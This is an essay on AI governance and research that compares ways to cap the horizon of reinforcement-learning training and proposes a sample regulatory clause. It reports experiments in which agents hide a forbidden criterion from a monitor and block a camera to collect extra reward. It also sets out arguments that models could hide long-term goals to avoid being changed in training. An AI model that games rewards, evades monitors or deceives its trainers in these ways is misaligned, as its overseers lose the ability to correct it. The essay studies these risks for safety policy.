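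The monitor meant to catch mentions of nationality almost never flagged either version. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary version still hid nationality in the tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it found the hidden method first. A longer horizon rewards plans that pay off late, but the model's existing habits influence which of those plans it discovers, so a model with different habits might give a different result in the same test.

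### From failure to the intended behaviour to blocking the camera

Both language tasks have only two steps, so they can't show what happens as the horizon gradually grows. To test that, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated four-by-four board. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. But the agent can score twice by first blocking the camera's view with one of the two boxes, then getting both into the hole.

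Suppose the intended solution takes 6 moves and the camera trick takes 18. Their returns are

intended: 1 − 6 × 0.01 = 0.94

camera trick: 2 − 18 × 0.01 = 1.82

If the agent counts only the next 3 moves, neither reward is close enough to matter, so it has no reason to approach the hole. If it counts 10 moves, it can reach the 0.94 reward and does what the designers wanted, but if it counts 18, it blocks the camera.

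The same progression appeared when the agent had no approval reward or a noisy one. The researchers calculated approval from a policy that always pushes in one box, then added random errors to make it noisy. With perfect approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead already behaved as intended, and a long enough horizon again led it to block the camera. Very noisy approval led to more camera-blocking than no approval.

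Larger boards lengthened both the intended solution and the trick, so both required a longer horizon. In another version, the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, which lengthened the trick and let the agent behave well at longer horizons. The safe horizon therefore depends on the length of the shortest trick, which nobody knows in a real task. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate. A single cap for all tasks would have to be set conservatively for the task with the shortest harmful plan, or it would miss some harmful plans.

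In another experiment, training started from a neural network that always blocked the camera. One-step training with perfect approval removed the habit in about as many training steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This matters because developers may apply a cap to models already trained with long horizons. It also shows that MONA does more than keep a model from discovering the trick, since this agent knew it from the start. But unlearning one trick on a sixteen-square board is much easier than finding and removing a hidden habit in a large language model.

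### When a longer horizon made no difference

In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues report another task in which the horizon had no lasting effect. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and each could afford to pay more than the other in exactly half of them. They could profit over the whole series by taking turns letting each other win for a penny. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to lead to this turn-taking, and MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, to lead to normal bidding.

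Both methods ended in normal bidding, though the ordinary agents did try to cooperate during training. In one scheme, an agent opened at 0.0001 if it could pay a lot and at 0.01 if it couldn't. These attempts raised their rewards but never became stable. The researchers attribute the instability to the difficulty of training several agents at once over much longer episodes.

Such a result shows only that this training setup didn't find the plan, which doesn't prove that long-horizon training is harmless. Better training could find the plan later under the same incentive. The reward a model earns also doesn't have to rise steadily with its horizon, as Farquhar and colleagues showed with their three-step problem. It is therefore worth testing several horizons and training budgets instead of one short run and one long one.

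### A reproduction with learned approval

Heath rechecked the camera result in 2026 using the original researchers' released result files. This confirmed their calculations, but he did not repeat the training. He then replaced the perfect approval with two simple learned predictors. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the chance that it belonged to the trick. The reward was the difference between the two estimates.

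| Training | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended | Fails at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| One-step, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| One-step, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% | not reported |

The agent in the last row may look safe only because it rarely managed to do anything useful. An agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, and this one trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath says that longer training might make the agent competent or bring the trick back. He tried horizons of one and four steps, mostly with a single run of each, which is too little data to show a trend. A test of a horizon cap should always report failures separately, because a drop in cheating may only mean that the model has become worse at everything.

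*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study also inspired by the loan task, trained models to make loan decisions based on simple criteria such as nationality or age. It examined whether the models mention those criteria in their reasoning, but didn't vary the horizon.

### Do short tasks teach only short-range abilities?

The horizon could also affect how far ahead a model can plan. Motwani and colleagues provide some evidence with their chains of school maths questions, which grew in stages from one question to five. The table gives the percentage of chains the model solved at each length.

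| Training | 2 questions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.06 | 20.07 | 6.70 | 3.57 | 0.00 |
| Single questions only | 37.14 | 21.43 | 6.70 | 3.87 | 0.00 |
| Up to 2 questions | 56.22 | 28.57 | 12.06 | 6.25 | 0.49 |
| Up to 3 questions | 56.22 | 37.76 | 15.55 | 8.63 | 0.25 |
| Up to 5 questions | 58.51 | 36.39 | 18.77 | 9.82 | 2.22 |

The second row shows a version of the model trained on single questions with as much computation as the full five-stage course. It hardly got better at longer chains. But training on chains of two also helped with chains of three, four and five, which the model hadn't yet practised. After the full course, it could solve a few chains of eight. The model's ability therefore extended somewhat beyond the lengths it trained on, but far from indefinitely.

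Gradual lengthening was essential. A version that trained only on chains of five ended up solving 1.49 per cent of them, fewer than before training. An even mixture of all five lengths did worse still, at 0 per cent. Motwani and colleagues explain why long chains are so hard to learn from directly. Suppose a chain has ten questions and the model gets each one right half the time, provided everything before it was right. It solves the whole chain about once in 1,000 attempts, so it almost never sees a reward. Now suppose it has first learned to get each of the first nine right 93 per cent of the time. Then

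0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52

so it reaches the last question in good order about half the time, and about a quarter of its attempts earn a reward. In their simplified model, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with length if training starts on full chains, but only in proportion to length if training proceeds in stages.

Barak and Edelman expected such rare rewards to hold back long-horizon training. Staged training is one way around the problem. With staged training, a cap on length could also have a large effect on ability, because it would remove stages that prepare the model for later ones. This model scored 6.25 per cent on chains of five questions after the stages up to two questions, and 9.82 per cent after the remaining stages.

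However, only some caps would do this. Each chain is a single prompt with a single answer that a program can grade immediately, so it counts as one environment step with almost no consequence reach, whether it has one question or five. A cap on tokens could limit this training, but a cap on steps or reach would not. Motwani and colleagues built their long tasks entirely from existing short questions, so a developer that reports training on short problems would still have to say whether it had joined them together.

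The effect also spread to other subjects, though unevenly. The score on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.10 to 10.52 per cent, compared with a rise to 6.88 per cent after ordinary training on single questions. The score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.90 to 47.10, whereas training on single questions lowered it to 12.40. The geometry score fell slightly, from 3.70 to 2.60. These results come mainly from a model with three billion parameters, and better models may already have learned to handle long chains from other data.

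This is partly good news for supporters of a cap on consequence reach, because developers could keep training long reasoning while giving up rewards for distant effects. But the cap would then permit models capable of long-range planning, and its benefit would depend on whether those models also acquire long-range goals.

### Why short training might produce short-term goals

In his June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah argued that it probably would produce short-term goals. Shah leads the work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and is the senior author of the MONA paper, though he was speaking for himself. His argument has four steps:

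1. Developers could easily train a model to deceive people by accident, for example through rewards that deception can raise.
2. They will train on attempts of "a week or a month at most", not on attempts that last a year.
3. By default, such a model learns to seek a high score at the end of that week or month, and cheats when cheating helps.
4. An attempt to take over the world would need a much longer-term goal than that.

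Shah concedes that deception learned on short tasks might generalize to long ones, and says he knows of no argument that rules it out. But he claims people shouldn't expect it without a further reason. He says much the same about the cheating that current models already do.

The second step is a prediction about what companies will do, and they may do otherwise if training on longer horizons is profitable. A horizon cap would require them to act as predicted, so people who find the rest of Shah's argument convincing have a reason to support one. The cap would need to account for simulated time, because a model trained on thousands of simulated business years would get plenty of practice at pursuing rewards a year away, even if each attempt lasted less than an hour.

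The fourth step is also less certain for a month than for a week. A very capable model might be able to seize control of its reward within a month, in which case the short-term goal would be enough to motivate it to do so.

### How longer goals could arise anyway

Carlsmith describes two ways in which a model could acquire goals that reach beyond its incentivized episode.

One possibility is that a model develops a longer-term goal independently of the training horizon, and training fails to remove it. Carlsmith argues that goals don't normally come with a time limit. If a developer gives a model five minutes to solve a maths problem, the natural goal for it to learn is to solve the problem, and that goal doesn't expire after five minutes. Making a model indifferent to everything after a certain moment may take extra work that nobody knows how to do.

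Training discourages pursuit of a longer-term goal when it lowers the model's reward. Suppose the model spends its five minutes writing an open letter that urges humanity to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this gives the best chance of an eventual solution. It earns no reward, so training discourages the behaviour. A developer can create such situations, for example by offering a coin-collecting model a choice between a few coins now and many coins after the episode, and training against the second choice.

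Carlsmith thinks this can work well as long as the model lacks situational awareness, meaning that it doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it does, a model that wants coins over all time may take the few coins now to keep training from changing its goal. The offer no longer distinguishes it from a model that only cares about the present episode. The developer therefore has to detect the longer goal before the model is clever enough to hide it.

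The other route starts with a model that already has situational awareness and whose goal isn't quite what training rewards. Carlsmith's example is a science assistant that wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, which sometimes distracts it from the task and lowers its reward. Training could correct this by making the assistant care about the task. But it could also make the assistant want to satisfy its curiosity far into the future. The assistant would then have a reason to do the task well now, so that training leaves its goal unchanged and it can pursue its curiosity later. In this case, training creates the longer-term goal because having that goal leads to higher reward.

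This second story faces a serious objection. Training changes a model through tiny adjustments, and each one has to improve the reward. If an adjustment extends the assistant's curiosity from one day to two, but training can still alter the assistant within those two days, the assistant has no more reason to cooperate than before. Carlsmith compares this to slightly changing the connections in a man's brain to turn him from someone who mainly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future. He doesn't consider the objection decisive, because people have poor intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a system with so many parameters, and similar intuitions once led people to think that eyes couldn't evolve.

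The choice of unit also matters here because a model may not think in days. Carlsmith suggests that it could learn its limits in units such as tokens, simulated steps or clicks. Suppose a model learns to negotiate in fifty emails with a simulated supplier who answers within seconds. If it has learned to care about the result after fifty emails, it will plan about twelve minutes ahead in the simulator and about a month ahead with a real supplier. Its goal would be the same in both cases, but a cap on real time would have limited only the twelve minutes. This is another reason to count the period that a simulation covers.

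Shah and Carlsmith mostly disagree about how much to expect from generalization, and neither rules it out. Shah's default seems reasonable for goals that come only from reinforcement learning, but models also learn from human text and from other training that shapes their character. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's character could lead it to pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Their experiments can't show how often this happens, because they compared the two methods on the training tasks and didn't test a model with short-horizon training on a longer task.

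A fairly simple test would be to train a model on short episodes, then stop training and let it choose between a small gain now and a larger one much later than the end of any episode it had seen. If the model consistently chose the later gain, that would show that its goals extended beyond the training horizon. Choosing the immediate gain would be weaker evidence that they did not, especially if the model might suspect it was being tested.

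### An experiment that would separate the four measures

None of the experiments above compares tokens, environment steps, clock time and consequence reach on one model, and none uses one of the most capable models of 2026. MONA changes which later rewards count, and the maths chains change how much dependent reasoning fits into one answer, so a drafter can't learn from either what would happen if an attempt simply took longer.

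A direct comparison could have a model negotiate a price with a simulated supplier over ten emails. Suppose that inventing a rival offer in the first email annoys the supplier, who asks for slightly more in the next reply but eventually settles for a lower price. In the baseline, each email is scored only on the supplier's next reply, so training doesn't reward inventing the offer. The researcher would then change one thing at a time.

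| Change | What it increases |
|---|---|
| Allow 20,000 tokens of reasoning before each email instead of 1,000 | Tokens |
| Make the model look up five stock figures before each email | Environment steps |
| Pause the simulation for an hour between emails, with nothing changing | Clock time |
| Let the final price count towards the score of every email | Consequence reach |

If the incentive works as the theory predicts, only the last change should make the model invent rivals more often. The researcher should combine that change with the extra reasoning, since the model may need longer to discover that lying increases its reward. If longer reasoning increased the lying only when the final price counted toward the reward, the number of tokens would affect whether the model finds the plan, and reach would determine whether training rewards it.

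The experiment would still cover only short delays. With a real supplier and a one-month horizon, the model would have too few chances to learn from results, so a researcher would probably have to simulate the months.

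## Writing the definition and applying it to six training runs

Until someone runs an experiment like that, a drafter can compare definitions by applying them to cases. The six training runs in this table are invented. Token counts cover only text the model writes. Generation times assume 60 tokens a second, except for the simulated shop, which runs on hardware about seven times as fast.

| Invented run | Tokens | Environment steps | Generation time | What decides the reward |
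|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answer | 100,000 | 1 | 28 minutes | A program checks the answer at once |
| Research task | 200,000 | 300 | 56 minutes | A grader scores the report, 2 hours after the start |
| Recommendation | 50 | 1 | Under a second | Whether the user returns within 30 days |
| Software project | 5 million, with compaction | 3,000 | 23 hours | Hidden tests, 30 hours after the start |
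| Simulated shop | 1 million | 2,000 | Up to 40 minutes | Money in the bank after a simulated year, which takes 40 minutes |
| Chat reply | 500 | 1 | 8 seconds | An immediate prediction of the user's satisfaction in a month |

Suppose four countries each adopt a different cap: 32,000 tokens, 50 environment steps, one hour of generation, and one day of consequence reach. The numbers are only illustrative. The next table shows which runs would be legal in each country.

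| Run | 32,000 tokens | 50 steps | 1 hour of generation | 1 day of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research task | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software project | No | No | No | No |
| Simulated shop | No | No | Yes | Depends on the calendar |
| Chat reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the prediction |

### Why the caps disagree

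The maths answer exceeds only the token cap. The model writes a long answer, but nobody responds until it has finished, and a program then assigns the reward within seconds.

The research task exceeds the token and step caps because the model looks things up 300 times. Its reach is two hours, so the reach cap allows it. That is reasonable if the tools only fetch documents. If they include email, the model could mislead someone and benefit from it within the two hours, and a one-day cap would allow that too. The task is four minutes under the generation cap, but if the model generated 50 tokens a second instead of 60, the same task would take 67 minutes and exceed it.

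The recommendation is the reverse of the maths answer, since only the reach cap forbids it.

All four caps forbid the software project if the whole project counts as one episode. Suppose the developer compacts the context after every 32,000 tokens and calls each stretch an episode. The project becomes 157 episodes, each with about 19 tool calls and 9 minutes of generation. Each would last less than 12 minutes and appear to satisfy every cap, even though the developer still uses one reward at the end of the project to train on all of them.

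The project also reveals a weakness in consequence reach. The project's reach is 30 hours, of which the model spends 23 generating text. If the developer doubles the generation speed, the reach falls to about 18 hours, which a one-day cap would allow. Faster chips shorten the reach of a long task because the model's own later work lies between its first action and the reward. They don't shorten the reach of a single recommendation, because the user still takes a month to return.

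Whether the generation cap allows the simulated shop also depends on the hardware. At 60 tokens a second, the shop would take 4.6 hours and be illegal. Under the reach cap, the result depends on whether reach is measured in real or simulated time, because the first decision has a reach of 40 minutes in real time and a year in simulated time.

The chat reply has a reach of a few seconds if a person scores it by judging whether the advice is sound. The score could instead come from a program fitted to surveys that earlier users answered a month after getting advice. The reach is then a month, provided that the cap counts the full period a fitted prediction covers. The other three caps treat both versions the same.

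### Why treaty drafts limit computing power

An inspector can check a token or step cap before training begins, because the developer sets the maximum in advance. Proposals to limit AI training by treaty also rely on advance checks, but they count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs.

The best-developed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models if it uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and the developer would have to report each one before it starts and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP.

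Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose to limit computing power instead because it is "relatively easy to define and measure" and "an available proxy". They also point out that a numerical limit prevents arguments about wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which left less room for dispute than a ban on "large" tests would have.

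*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a fuller defence of counting computing power. A cloud company can verify how much a developer used without seeing the developer's code. A developer who uses less to evade a limit will generally get a less capable model, if the training method stays the same. Computing power is also related to risk, because more of it tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk.

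None of these links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models to scrutinize, and would base most safety measures on tests of the model. In general, they think cruder proxies should carry less costly and less definitive requirements. Scher and colleagues would ban training based on the same proxy. They differ from Heim and Koessler mainly in how bad they think a mistake would be, since they believe a limit set too high could lead to human extinction.

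### What a horizon cap can borrow from them

The treaty drafts show that a cap doesn't need a number derived from theory. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and let officials revise them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a stated level of compute. The levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports another, by Bilge, at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If proposed horizon caps also varied by a factor of a thousand and the strictest was one day, the loosest would be nearly three years.

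Their draft also shows how to protect a unit from manipulation. Computers can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so a developer might try to lower the operation count by changing the number format. Scher and colleagues count operations in two ways and use the higher total. A horizon cap could likewise measure both real and simulated time and use whichever is longer.

However, the precedent doesn't justify a cap on tokens or steps just because we can count them in advance. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are fairly regular relationships between computing power and model performance, but no comparable law relating tokens or steps to long-range planning. In the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, two versions of a model had the same length limits, and only the one that received credit for later rewards learned to cheat.

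Developers can also reduce tokens and steps more easily than computing power without making the model worse, for example by putting fifty commands into one script.

Computing power can't replace a measure of the horizon either. Osogami cites a common estimate that training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token. Take a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters and a million attempts at each task. Counting only the tokens the model writes, and ignoring the cost of generating them,

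maths answers: 6 × 10¹¹ × (10⁶ × 100,000) = 6 × 10²² FLOP

recommendations: 6 × 10¹¹ × (10⁶ × 50) = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Under the MIRI draft, the maths training would need approval because it uses six times the reporting threshold. The recommendation training uses about a three-hundredth of the threshold, so the developer could train on month-long results without reporting it.

Verification is the other important difference. The owner of the chips can measure how much computing they did, but that doesn't show whether a reward depends on what a user does next month, so somebody has to read the code that calculates the reward. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could already do this for larger runs, because American and Chinese teams would visit the training site to check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The draft's definition of these techniques includes reinforcement learning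 algorithms, so a horizon cap could be added to the list, which would then approve reinforcement learning only up to a certain horizon. Small runs like the recommendation training would still escape inspection.

### A sample clause

In the following clause, computing power determines which models are covered, step count determines which runs are reviewed, and consequence reach determines what is forbidden.

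1. **Scope.** This rule covers every model whose training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and every model that a developer uses to teach a covered model.
2. **Limit.** A developer may not train a covered model by reinforcement learning if any action has a consequence reach of more than 24 hours.
3. **Reach.** The consequence reach of an action is the longest possible time from the action to an event that it could influence and that can alter an update made for it. An event counts unless the developer shows that the action could not influence it.
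4. **Episodes.** An episode ends only where no later reward can alter the update for an earlier action.
5. **Simulated time.** For events in a simulation, the reach is the real time or the simulated time, whichever is longer.
6. **Predicted effects.** If a score comes from a predictor fitted to recorded outcomes, the reach includes the full period between the recorded actions and those outcomes. If a person or an AI judges an action without observing its results, the reach ends with the judgement. The developer must disclose any outcome data from which an AI judge learned.
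7. **Review.** Before training starts, a developer must notify the regulator of any run in which an episode can exceed 50 environment steps, or in which the reward uses people's behaviour after the model's last action or a predictor fitted to such behaviour. Each command in a script counts as a step. The notice must list every input to the reward and the latest event on which it depends.

The 10²⁵ in paragraph 1 is the figure in the EU AI Act. Cohen and colleagues wanted strict controls on the resources needed to build dangerous agents. Paragraph 1 uses resources for a more modest purpose, to spare small developers the paperwork. It counts the computing power used in all stages of training. Heim and Koessler would count only the first stage, partly because later stages usually used about 1 per cent as much computing power and rarely more than 14 per cent. They wrote in 2024, before developers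 began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models on a large scale.

Paragraph 1 includes teachers because of a loophole in existing compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing an existing model can reduce the computing power needed for a new one by up to about 90%. The paper suggests that regulators account for this reduction when they calculate the total. No one knows a comparable figure for how much long-range planning a student picks up from its teacher, so it is simpler to apply the limit to both.

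Under paragraph 3, an event counts unless the developer proves that it doesn't. The EU AI Act similarly presumes that a model above its threshold has "high-impact capabilities".

A single score may combine an immediate reward with approval of an action's expected usefulness, and Farquhar and colleagues note that the difference between the two can be subtle. Paragraph 6 therefore doesn't require the developer to separate them. The regulator only needs to know what the judge had seen and what any predictor had learned from.

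The notice in paragraph 7 is a short version of a document that *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed. Developers of reinforcement learning systems would publish a record of what feedback the system uses, how they measure its performance and why they made those choices. The paper lists the choice of horizon as one of four kinds of design decision that create risks. It argues that these risks come from how a developer sets up the task, so somebody should examine the set-up beforehand instead of only testing the finished system. Developers would revise the document as the system or its surroundings changed, and a regulator could require them to update the notice in the same way.

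A step count alone would be a poor trigger for review, because the recommendation and the chat reply each take one step. Paragraph 7 therefore adds a yes-or-no question for the developer about whether the reward uses people's later behaviour. A token trigger would add little except reviews of long mathematical reasoning. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero had an initial output limit of 32,768 tokens, so a trigger of 32,000 would have covered it from the start. A command in a script is also hard to define precisely, but an error in that definition leads only to an unnecessary notice or a missed review, and the limit in paragraph 2 applies either way.

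If all six models are large enough to be covered, the clause gives these results.

| Run | Needs a notice | Legal | A change that would make it legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answer | No | Yes | None needed |
| Research task | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Recommendation | Yes | No | Reward only what users do within a day |
| Software project | Yes | No | Score two 15-hour halves separately, with no later reward affecting the first half |
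| Simulated shop | Yes | No | Score each decision by its results within one simulated day |
| Chat reply, fitted predictor | Yes | No | Use a judge who hasn't seen such outcomes |
| Chat reply, independent judge | No | Yes | None needed |

### What each choice costs

The one-day limit allows harmful plans that succeed within a day, including the hidden nationality signals in the loan experiment. A one-minute limit would stop some of these plans, but it would also forbid the research task and most other work with tools. The one-day limit forbids the software project, but a developer with fast enough chips could make the project legal without changing what it rewards. A drafter could prevent this by making the 50-step trigger a second limit, but that would also forbid the research task.

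Counting simulated time forbids some useful training, such as work with simulated glaciers. It could also forbid the hindsight training that made shopping chatbots more honest, although the developer could often avoid this by having the simulated customer unpack the television the same evening instead of a week later.

The rule also depends on developers labeling simulated time honestly. The designer of the simulated shop could relabel its year as a single day with 365 rounds of sales. The shop's 2,000 steps would still trigger a review, and the reviewer would have to estimate how long these events take in a real shop. There is no formula for this estimate, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about it.

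Exempting independent judges preserves approval rewards but weakens the guarantee, because Carlsmith warns that rewards based on predictions could still produce a model that plans far ahead. The judge of the chat replies might reward the kind of long-term thinking that the cap was meant to discourage.

The developer also has to prove that an action couldn't influence an event. This is easy for the maths answer but could be expensive for the recommendation service, since users talk to each other and one user's recommendation may affect whether another returns. The regulator needs people who understand training code well enough to question the developer's claims, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

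### The case for a single number

A clause with seven paragraphs gives lawyers a lot to argue about. It would be much simpler to say:

**No update may use an action that is more than 24 hours old.**

An inspector could check this rule from the timestamps on the training data, without reading the reward code or deciding what caused what. Of the six examples, the rule allows the maths answer and the research task and forbids the recommendation and the software project, as the full clause does. Unlike the full clause, it also allows the simulated shop, and it allows the chat reply with either kind of scoring.

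The rule would also forbid some harmless training. A maths answer that waited in a queue over the weekend would be too old to use, although nothing in the meantime could affect its score. Developers would have to discard old attempts they might otherwise reuse. These drawbacks are fairly small, because a developer can usually grade maths answers again or generate new attempts.

The larger problem is that the rule is easy to get around. If the streaming service scored its recommendations with a predictor fitted to last year's records, every action would be only seconds old when the update happened. A value function could bring a longer task under the limit in the same way. The rule would also miss effects that pass from one attempt to the next through files or returning users.

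A token or step cap would be just as short, but either would allow the recommendation run. The token cap would also sacrifice the most ability. The step cap would at least forbid the simulated shop run, which the timestamp rule allows.

The timestamp rule is therefore the best of the single-number rules for training on real events, and a regulator with a small staff might reasonably start with it. Adding paragraphs 5 and 6 would close the loopholes for simulations and fitted predictors, but the inspector would then have to read the reward code. Even the timestamp rule would be hard to enforce between countries that refuse to show each other that code, because a developer can falsify a log. These countries would need inspectors at the training site to record when each attempt began, or they would have to count computing power instead, which doesn't limit the horizon.
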